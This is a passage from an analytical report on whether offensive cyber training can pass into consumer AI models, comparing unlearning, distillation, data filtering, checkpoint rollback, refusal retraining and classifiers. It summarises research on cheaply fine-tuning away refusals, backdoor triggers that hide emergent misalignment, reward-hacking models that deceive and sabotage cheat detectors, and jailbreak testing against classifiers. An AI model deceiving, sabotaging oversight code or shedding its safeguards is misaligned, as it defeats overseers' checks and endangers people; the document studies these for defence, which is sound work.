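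Other attempts at localisation have been less successful. Proud and Fram (2026) tested four methods in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, and none clearly beat untargeted editing. One lowered a model's accuracy on film directors from 90% to 66–70% before it began damaging neighbouring film facts. They did not test Das and Roy's method, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other.

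### Low scores and real removal

Proud and Fram also showed how a test can miss surviving knowledge. They trained two models to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then used a weaker model to generate possible answers and asked the trained models whether each was correct. When the true answer was among them, the trained models rated it highest 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model, so they had clearly retained the knowledge. An attacker would have gained little here, since the weaker model's own top answers were right about as often overall.

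Testing a model's internal layers can also wrongly suggest that knowledge has been removed. Before unlearning, Das and Roy could use a simple classifier to read biology answers from the model's middle layers with just over 76% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 68% after unlearning by gradient ascent and about 32% after their own method. But the model treated with their method regained most of its lost accuracy after a short retraining.

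Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give a mathematical reason for this. Let s be the direction in weight space that raises the skill score fastest, and let a be the direction in which one step of the attacker's training moves the weights. For a small step size η, the rise in the score is approximately

η × (s · a),

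where s · a measures how far the two directions agree. The model's current score doesn't appear in this formula. Two models can therefore perform equally badly today while one of them relearns the skill much faster, so evaluators need to retrain a model to find out whether its unlearning will last.

### How quickly the skill comes back

Das and Roy retrained their unlearned models on 100 biology examples. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% before any unlearning.

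| Method | Before retraining | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Das and Roy's localised method | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

After 25 steps, the model unlearned by gradient ascent had regained 85% of its lost accuracy, while the locally edited model had regained 25%. By 100 steps, they had regained 99% and 76%. The localised method slows an attacker down considerably, but 100 steps is very little training.

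These figures don't measure capability residue as defined earlier. The experiment had no matched control that had never learned the biology, so some of the rise could be new learning. But 100 examples are unlikely to have retaught the model nearly everything it had known before.

Proud and Fram found that a practical skill recovered even faster. They tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl and measured the result by running the programs it wrote. Editing one layer reduced the ability gradually, and in all five runs they could stop before other skills suffered unacceptable damage. All five models then regained at least half of their lost Perl performance from eight examples.

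Stronger edits were harder to control. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In a separate set of five runs, they tried to protect Bash, a related programming language, by adding it to the retain set, but every run exceeded the damage limit for Bash before it had removed enough of the model's Perl ability.

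An attacker may not need examples of the skill to restore it. Most unlearning removes a chosen subject, but Sasaki and colleagues kept one subject, such as medicine, and removed everything else. Prompts designed to get around a model's refusals then succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 29% for one of the original models. But after the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on 400 ordinary instructions, the success rate rose to about 40%. The method would also suit a general consumer product badly, because it removes harmless skills too. One model that kept only medicine solved less than 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 71% before unlearning.

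McKinney and colleagues found something similar with Wikipedia text. After 200 steps of training on it, models treated with two older unlearning methods returned to their original biology scores. Their own method resisted the Wikipedia text better, but nearly all the biology performance came back after training on related scientific papers. A developer could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning by updating the product. It should test for hacking skill again after every update, even when the new training data is unrelated.

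Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In Proud and Fram's gentlest retraining attack, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16 bits. With a learning rate at least ten times higher, nearly all of the recovered ability remained. Rounding can also erase the unlearning itself, so evaluators need to test the exact file that users will run.

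### Reapplying the update or blocking relearning

A developer that keeps control of the weights can respond when unlearning wears off. McKinney and colleagues save the difference between the unlearned model and the original, then add it to any version that someone has fine-tuned since:

repaired model = fine-tuned model + (unlearned model − original model).

This lowered the biology scores again, even for models retrained directly on the forget set, and it worked better with their update than with updates from older methods. A company that sells fine-tuning could add the saved update to each customer's private copy before putting the copy into use. The protection would still depend on the company, because someone who stole the weights could retrain them and leave the update out.

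Li and colleagues try to make the retraining less effective with a method they call gradient sealing. They briefly train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and record which internal gates become more active. They then discard the copy and train those gates in the original model into a range where changes to their inputs barely affect their outputs. Retraining then has less effect through these gates, because the size of its adjustments depends on how sensitive the gates' outputs are to their inputs.

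They then attacked the sealed model with new documents on the forbidden subject. After 125 steps it scored 30.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, against 43.8% for a model with no defence and 31.1% for the best rival method. In biology the figures were 34.1%, 65.4% and 34.8%. In both subjects the sealed model scored well below the undefended model, but less than one percentage point below the best rival method.

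The attack Li and colleagues used was probably too mild to show how durable any of these defences are. Their learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶, while McKinney and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, two and a half times higher, on the same 7-billion-weight model. RMU was the best rival to sealing in Li and colleagues' biology test, where it kept the score below 35%, but the attack by McKinney and colleagues restored nearly all of an RMU model's biology performance. Although the two attacks also differed in data and length, sealing needs to survive the stronger one before a developer could rely on it.

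Sealing also failed in one of Li and colleagues' tests, which used invented facts about fictional authors. They sealed a model with 9 billion weights against one set of facts about 20 authors, then trained it on different facts about the same people. After five passes through the data, it had learned the new facts as well as an undefended model did. When they used the same facts for sealing and training, sealing cut the learning roughly in half. A consumer developer might face a mismatch between the sealing and training material, because an agency's attack material is secret and the developer would have to seal the model using public substitutes.

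### From quiz questions to hacking

All of these experiments used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, and none tested whether a model could break into a computer. The retraining test by Das and Roy covered only biology. Other tests included cybersecurity but used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without being able to carry out an attack. McKinney and colleagues themselves call scoring at the level of random guessing on WMDP a poor proxy for how well unlearning worked.

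The Perl experiment is the closest to hacking, because the model had to produce programs that worked. It suggests that offensive skill would be harder to remove cleanly than a list of facts. Finding a flaw requires much of the same understanding of code as repairing one, so removing the offensive skill might also make the model a worse programming assistant.

Long attacks might make unlearning look more effective than it is. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, with no chance to retry. It finishes the whole attack 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If unlearning lowers its success rate on each step to 90%, it finishes only 12% of attacks. An evaluator would see a two-thirds fall in hacking ability, but retraining could reverse it by raising the success rate on each step by five points. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the effect would usually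 be smaller.

Skills may be harder to remove from larger models if they are stored in more places, or easier if they are kept more separate from other skills. The small-model results are still a good reason not to rest a safety case on unlearning if an attacker could retrain the model. Proud and Fram write, "Post-hoc unlearning cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today." Unlearning could be a useful extra protection against users who can only send prompts, provided the developer tests it with many kinds of questions.

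### Distillation into a fresh model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment that helps explain why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. The researchers trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, which is an ideal target for unlearning. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back, because the model had learned to answer as if it lacked the ability while its weights still supported it.

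They then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted ability, because its starting weights had never encoded that ability and the teacher's answers no longer demonstrated it.

A random start means training a new model, so the same researchers also developed UNDO, a method that takes less computing power. The developer unlearns the skill, copies the model's weights, partly scrambles the copy with random noise, and then trains it to imitate the unlearned original. More noise destroys more of the hidden skill, but repairing the copy then takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining would take, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of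 the original training data. These figures come from simple language and arithmetic tasks, though UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

Even 60% of the original training would be very expensive for the largest consumer models. But developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the hacking skill in the teacher first would add comparatively little to the cost. The student would still count as a descendant of the offensive model, and its developer should test it for reckless behaviour as well as hacking skill. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point, and a partly scrambled copy keeps some of the teacher's starting weights.

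### Filtering the data before training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. The paper found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training had left out.

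Filtering training data works well for specialised biology because a model can do most ordinary work without that knowledge. Hacking is much harder to filter out, because even if a developer removed exploit code and attack manuals, a model trained on ordinary software would still learn how programs fail. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model's ability to program.

Filtering the base model's training data also doesn't remove offensive skills added later. If a government fine-tunes the filtered model to carry out attacks and the developer builds a consumer product on that version, the product can still inherit those skills. Filtering would help most if the developer also filtered the data used to further train the consumer model and kept that model separate from the offensive branch.

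### What Anthropic tried with its Opus models

Anthropic has reported trying to reduce cyber skill in a public model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The phrase could refer to unlearning, data filtering or simply rewarding the model less for solving security exercises.

The outcome is hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's review of the model's safety tests, judged its cyber skill similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although it was more capable in general. General improvement usually makes a model better at hacking too, so the experiment may have held that skill back, but it may equally have done very little. Only comparing the model with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment could settle this.

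Anthropic later withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). Opus 5 still found flaws 79.4% of the time in a test on open-source software, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. But it turned flaws into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Opus 5 is also a cheaper model than Mythos 5, so the missing training may not explain the whole gap in exploits. But general weakness is unlikely to explain all of it either, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to Fable 5 in intelligence and the best available on some coding and office-work tests. More likely, withholding the training limited Opus 5's skill at exploiting flaws but barely affected its skill at finding them.

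Anthropic did not treat this gap as enough protection against misuse, even though Opus 5 is the closest documented parallel to a consumer model kept clear of offensive training. The company gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can search source code for flaws.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A consumer product built from a checkpoint saved before the offensive training can't inherit that training through its weights. In the earlier notation, the product is B + P, the base model plus public training, without the offensive change G. The developer doesn't have to find the offensive skill in the network or show that it has removed all of it.

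The main drawback of going back to the base model is that the developer must repeat any public training it did on top of the offensive branch. In an invented example, training the base model takes 100 units of computing power and public training takes 15, so going back to the base takes 15 units. UNDO at its strongest setting would take 60 to 80, if the savings found in small models held at this scale. If the developer mixed attack material into the base model's own training, the last clean checkpoint is older, and the developer may have to repeat most of the 100 units of training.

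The developer would also lose any useful skill the model gained from the offensive training, such as persistence on long tasks. It could teach that skill again with new, harmless examples. Reusing the offensive team's exercises would be quicker, but those exercises could also restore the attack skill.

Subtracting the offensive update might be a less expensive solution, but it may not remove all of the offensive skill. A developer that has already built a product with weights B + G + P′ knows G exactly, because it has the files from before and after the offensive training. Subtracting G leaves B + P′. Sasaki and colleagues tested a similar method, which subtracts an update associated with harmful behaviour. In a 7-billion-weight model, it cut the success rate of prompts designed to get around refusals from 29% to 7%. The public training produced P′ while G was in place, however, so some of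 its changes may have preserved or adapted the offensive skill. The developer would need to retrain the result alongside a matched control to find out whether any of that skill remained.

Starting from an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove anything that was already in B, so a clean branch could still be as good at finding flaws as Opus 5. The developer must also keep the classified model's outputs, exercises and grading models out of the public model's training, and outsiders will need evidence that the checkpoint is as old as the developer claims.

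Even so, starting from an earlier checkpoint is the best option for a developer that has a suitable one. Unlearning requires the developer to show that a skill is gone from the weights, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. It is easier to show from records which checkpoint the developer started from and what it trained on afterwards.

### The case for separate military models

A stricter policy would be to keep military and commercial models completely separate, with no common base, training data or teacher models. In October 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, published *Mind the Gap* by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. The paper concluded that it may be necessary to insulate military AI systems and personal data from commercial models.

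They were mainly concerned with how commercial models could affect military security. Commercial models learn from large amounts of public text, including personal information that an adversary could use for surveillance or targeting. Military systems built on the same models also inherit their weaknesses, which an enemy can study by buying the public product. Shared lineage also creates a risk in the other direction, from the military model to the consumer, and complete separation would reduce both risks.

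Khlaaf has since argued that these risks should be assessed independently, not by the AI companies themselves. The Pentagon's contracts ask the companies to forecast the dangers of future models, and in comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called relying on such forecasts a conflict of interest. Khlaaf also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The argument for independent assessment applies whether or not the models share a base.

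The obvious objection to training separate base models is cost. Suppose a base model costs 100 units to train and each specialised version adds 5. A military and a consumer model built from the same base would cost 110 units in total, while building them from separate bases would cost 210. A government might accept a smaller model to save money, but it would be weaker, and staff would be tempted to use the commercial product anyway.

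A shared base is also likely to be better tested, because millions of people use the public version and outside researchers look for its faults. Far fewer people would examine a military model built entirely in secret. If the two lines were separated, the consumer developer would also lose any evidence from the offensive programme about the shared base, though it can use that evidence only if the government shares it.

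Complete separation seems excessive for consumer safety alone. If the military version branches off from a commercial checkpoint and nothing returns from it, the public model avoids the offensive training without the cost of a second base model. The Pentagon's reported plan would branch military versions from commercial checkpoints, and a contract prohibiting the return of weights, data or methods would give consumers most of the benefit of separation at a much lower cost. The military case for separation is stronger, because an enemy could still practise on the public model and use what it learned against the military one.

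## Refusal training after a permissive version

A developer that can't remove an inherited offensive skill, and has no clean checkpoint to return to, can still try to stop the public from using the skill by training the model to refuse, putting classifiers around it, or both. If the model descends from a permissive version, which refuses less than the ordinary product, the developer also has to restore refusals that earlier training removed. This retraining is inexpensive, but further training can easily remove the refusals again, and a model that refuses in conversation may behave differently when it uses tools.

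### Three reasons a user gets no help

Suppose someone asks a public model to break into a company's network and gets nothing useful. There are three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the user sees | What would bring out the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | A failed or mistaken attempt | Teaching it the skill |
| The model declines | A refusal, or a harmless substitute | Other wording, or a little fine-tuning |
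| A classifier blocks the request | A notice, or an answer from another model | Turning the classifier off or getting past it |

A public model may fail a task because it can't do it, because it refuses, or because classifiers block it, and only the first reason supports an inability argument. Evaluators can rule out the classifiers if the developer lets them switch the classifiers off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this as a trusted testing partner, and it notes that these conditions don't reflect what the public can use. To tell refusal from inability, evaluators then need to fine-tune the refusals away or test a more permissive version. If a permissive sibling can do the task, the public model may be able to as well, although the sibling's extra training might have taught it the skill.

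The three explanations also combine. Let b be the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, r the share of the remaining requests that the model declines, and c the share of what is left that it answers competently. Then

share of harmful requests that get real help = (1 − b) × (1 − r) × c.

In an invented example, a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests, the model refuses 90% of those that get through, and 80% of its answers give real help, so 8 requests in 10,000 get real help. That number would rise to 80 without the refusals, or to 800 without the classifier if the model refused the same share of the extra requests. A developer that measures the refusal rate with the classifier off may overestimate how often the model refuses requests that get past the classifier, because their wording may also be harder for the model to recognise as harmful.

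### Making a permissive version and reversing it

A developer can make a model more permissive without changing its weights, by turning off classifiers or giving the model a standing instruction that its users are authorized to do the work. Neither change passes to a later product through the weights.

A developer can also fine-tune the model on sensitive requests paired with full answers, or use reinforcement learning that rewards answering and penalises refusing. Or it can start from a checkpoint saved before refusal training, when the model hadn't yet learned to decline. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, trained mainly to be more permissive, is a documented case of changing the weights. Anthropic's Claude Gov also refuses less, but the company hasn't explained how.

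To train refusals back into a descendant, the developer repeats ordinary refusal training and adds helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without those answers, the model would learn to refuse anything that mentions security. Unlike an ordinary model at this stage, the descendant has already learned to answer some of the harmful requests.

Refusal training is likely to miss some of the requests that the permissive version learned to answer. An agency may have trained that version on requests written in its own jargon, about equipment that few outsiders discuss. The public team can't write refusal examples for requests it has never seen, so it has to hope that the model generalises from the examples it has. The team's tests would probably leave out the same requests.

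### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon's policy is to seek permissive models. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo calling for models "free from usage policy constraints" that could restrict lawful military uses. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that this wording can cover a model's refusals and technical guardrails as well as its terms of use. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's policies.

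The military has ordinary reasons to want a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published on 8 September 2026, reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when a journalist asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. The article concerns a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. This version lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

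Whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Some days later, the lawyer wrote that the text was not final and that the government would send the correct document, but gave no definite date.

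OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the text appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the company had never agreed to such a requirement. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is narrower. It would still be true if the phrase had been in a contract that a later one replaced, or if the current contract expressed the same idea in other words. Evans's denial covers those possibilities, but OpenAI didn't provide the full contract to support it.

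OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked. The version for classified networks, signed on 27 February, keeps the heading about refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. No corrected P00003 appears to be public as of early December 2026.

OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after signing. The company said it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it kept full control over its safety stack (the classifiers and other protections around the model). It also said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

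OpenAI's statement leaves open what a Mission Model is. A model can have extensive safety training and still rarely refuse a cleared analyst, if the training taught it to help such users and refuse others. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. OpenAI's statement contradicts that reading but is compatible with a narrower one, that the model rarely refuses cleared users.

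Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, went further in a LinkedIn post quoted in Glover (2026), *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, writing that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". This is hard to reconcile with a draft that asked for models that rarely refuse. Mulligan may have been describing only the final negotiations in late February, after the department had dropped the request.

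Tillipman points out that the contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI's safety stack may block some of them, and the published terms don't establish which takes priority. If OpenAI relaxed its classifiers for the military to resolve this conflict, ChatGPT's weights wouldn't change. If it instead trained a Mission Model, that model would be a permissive sibling of ChatGPT and would affect the public product only if OpenAI later built on it or reused its outputs.

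### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The share of 330 harmful test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50%.

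Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. The Llama model answered 16.1% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on a public collection of ordinary instructions. Adding refusal examples to the training data reduced the harm but didn't restore the original behaviour. The researchers also trained a model that refused most harmful requests in a normal test but answered most of them when the prompt included a chosen phrase, so a model that passes a normal test could still be permissive.

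*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2025 conference paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, helped explain this weakness by comparing safety-trained models with their base models. The two differed mainly in the first few words of an answer, so refusal training had much less effect on how a model would continue a harmful answer already under way. Training on examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal made the refusals more robust, as did limiting how far fine-tuning could change those opening words.

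In the February 2026 paper *GRP-Obliteration*, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on a single prompt, a request for misinformation. The model then complied with 93% of the requests in a broad test of harmful topics, up from 13%, even though the training had covered only one topic.

All these experiments changed the weights, so they apply to a customer with fine-tuning access or someone who has stolen the weights, not to someone who can only send prompts. They also suggest that a permissive ancestor adds little to the risk from such attackers. If ten examples can remove an ordinary model's refusals, a descendant that needs only five is hardly more dangerous. Ancestry could matter more for users who can only send prompts, because they rely on gaps the developer left when it trained the refusals back in.

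A developer could measure those gaps with a matched control model that had the same refusal training but no permissive stage. The developer would send both models the same sensitive requests, including the agency's own, in many wordings, and compare how often each complies. If the agency won't share its requests, cleared staff could run the test and release only the two compliance rates.

### Removing a secret can damage refusals

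Unlearning and refusal training can also interfere with each other. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (June 2026), Sweeney studied models that had learned a useful skill, then some secrets (random codes paired with project names), and then to refuse questions connected with those secrets. Sweeney aimed to remove the secrets afterwards and keep the refusals.

Sweeney compared each edited model with one that had received the same refusal training but had never learned the secrets. For each model, let m be the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying. The measure of success is

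closure = (m of the edited model − m before editing) / (m of the comparison model − m before editing).

A closure of 1 means the edited model refuses as firmly as the comparison model. Zero means the edit made no difference, and a negative value means the model is less inclined to refuse than before the attempt to remove the secret. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that makes the unwanted text less likely, left closure far below 1 in every configuration.

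The likely reason is geometric. Refusal training stops near the bottom of a valley, where the training error for refusals is low and the ground is almost flat. Let g be the slope there, H the curvature, and d the direction in which unlearning moves the weights. A step of size α changes the refusal error by approximately

α(g · d) + ½α²(dᵀHd).

The first term is close to zero because the refusal loss is nearly flat at this point. If the loss curves upwards in direction d, the second term is positive, so the step makes refusals worse even though it targeted only the secret.

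Sweeney also proves that subtracting G, here the update that taught the secrets, isn't enough, because the later refusal training reacted to the secrets and no multiple of G can in general cancel that reaction. Sweeney estimates the reaction from one extra run of the refusal training, started from B − G, and subtracts part of the estimate too. This beat subtracting G alone in all 60 trials on three small models, and raised closure by 0.33 to 0.44 on average without making the secret much easier to detect.

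The extra run weakens the case for the method for a consumer developer, because a company that still has B and can repeat the refusal training could apply that training to B and get the clean model directly. Sweeney's method suits a developer that needs to keep the existing product's other characteristics. The experiments used models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights and mostly trained small add-ons, so the size of the damage in a frontier model is unknown. But any developer that applies unlearning after refusal training should test the refusals again.

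### Emergent misalignment

Offensive training might affect more than a model's skill and willingness to answer. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

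The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did, nor did a control model trained on secure code. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed a weaker effect of around 5%.

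This misalignment is different from losing refusals. The researchers also tested a model that others had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did, but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions. A permissive version can therefore behave well in other respects, and a model can have bad aims even if it still refuses harmful requests.

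One variant of the experiment is especially relevant to authorised offensive training. The assistant's answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it openly, for instance for a class on computer security. This educational version produced no misalignment on the main questions, so the difference apparently came from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

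In the other, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, more often than the model trained on insecure code alone. Without the trigger, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Which variant authorised offensive training resembles

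Authorised attack training looks most like the educational version, because the operator asks for an attack and the model provides it without concealing anything from them. If the training examples make the authorisation clear, they give the model little reason to learn that it harms its users.

Insecure code in a classroom harms nobody, so it is an imperfect comparison for a real operation, which has a target. Training might include examples of deceiving employees or hiding from defenders, and these could teach a model that deception is acceptable whenever it serves the task. Raw transcripts of attacks might also not mention permission.

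If the authorisation always arrives in the same form, it could become a trigger. Suppose every offensive example begins with the same statement that a cleared operator is using a classified system. The model may learn to behave differently when that statement is present. Later consumer training, which never includes the statement, would then reinforce good behaviour only in its absence. Public tests would also omit the statement, so they could miss the behaviour it triggers, as Betley and colleagues' tests did when they left out the trigger.

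In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned rewards. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent with tools.

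Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept cheating. This result supports the lesson of the educational variant under more realistic conditions. It also suggests that an offensive programme could protect later products by stating in its training data the authority for each exercise, and by varying the wording so that no single phrase becomes a trigger.

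Follow-up studies in 2026 made the effect harder to dismiss as a quirk of one model. In January, *Nature* published an expanded version of Betley and colleagues' study, in which the rate of misaligned answers reached about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in base models that had never had refusal training, so the loss of refusals can't fully explain it. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher model can spread the effect just by scoring a student model's answers, so the concern also applies to a developer that reuses an offensive model as a grader.

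The effect can be easy to reverse, at least on the surface. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found that training a misaligned model on about 120 good examples eliminated misaligned answers on their test. Consumer training uses far more examples. Given Anthropic's results, though, a developer should test an offensive model's descendant on agentic tasks and with prompts that resemble the offensive training before concluding that the effect is gone.

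### What Fable 5's classifiers cover

Anthropic's Fable 5 is plainly capable, so the argument for its safety depends on safeguards. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists refusal training among these, along with classifiers and later analysis of misuse. But Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which defenders use for work that includes writing exploits. Refusals strong enough to stop the public would also hinder defenders, unless they depended on the instructions given to each version. Most of Fable 5's protection against cyberattacks must therefore come from outside the weights.

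Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to sort requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are normal work for professionals but dangerous when others do it. Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging, patching and reading logs.

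The classifiers should block everything in the first two groups and allow benign work. They also block a large part of the low-risk group as a "safety margin", so that a disguised attack has to look very innocent to get through. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable 5's other classifiers. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no hacking.

A developer can change what its classifiers block at any time without changing the model's weights. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology. A safety case for such a product therefore has to specify which version of the classifiers it covers.

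### How well the classifiers have held

Before the launch in June, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past the protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. SC Media reported about 100,000 attempts in total and two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 did not comply with any of them.

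In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

The UK institute got further in less time, making progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief testing period. This fits its wider experience. When the UK government presented the institute's survey of two years of testing in December 2025, it reported that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

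The bounty result is good evidence, but a determined attacker might still succeed. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of k per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000k), which is 5% when k is 0.003. So at the usual level of statistical confidence, the result can't rule out a rate of about one jailbreak every 330 hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work, which a criminal group could pay for. A more skilled attacker might need less time, as the institute's progress suggests, though Anthropic's monitoring might catch them first.

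A partial bypass emerged within days of the launch. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government imposed its export controls on 12 June after learning of this. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming work. Anthropic says testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

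On 30 June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, the later and more capable model, Anthropic widened the safety margin and reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The second statement uses a different standard from the first. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's proposed draft scale, so the statement does not rule out that someone has found a jailbreak of high or medium severity.

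Outside testing may also have become weaker. With Mythos 5.1, the UK institute was reportedly left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### What knowledge of a permissive relative gives an attacker

People who have used a permissive relative know things about the public model that its other users have to guess. They know which tasks the shared base can do, so they don't waste effort on tasks it can't. They have seen complete answers, so they can tell when the public model gives a wrong or deliberately weakened one. If both models learned their refusals from the same data, these people may also have noticed which subjects the refusals never covered.

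Such knowledge helps more against refusals than against classifiers like Fable 5's, unless the permissive version ran with adjusted classifiers of its own.

Anthropic's severity scale could underrate a jailbreak that starts in a classified programme. The scale adds up four scores: how much capability a jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last of these, which makes sense if the reporter has told the company. If an agency's staff know about a jailbreak and the company doesn't, it is just as hard for outsiders to obtain, but nobody will be working on a fix. Assessors can raise a score when the formula underestimates the risk, but only for jailbreaks they have heard about.

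## What a developer can disclose about a classified relative

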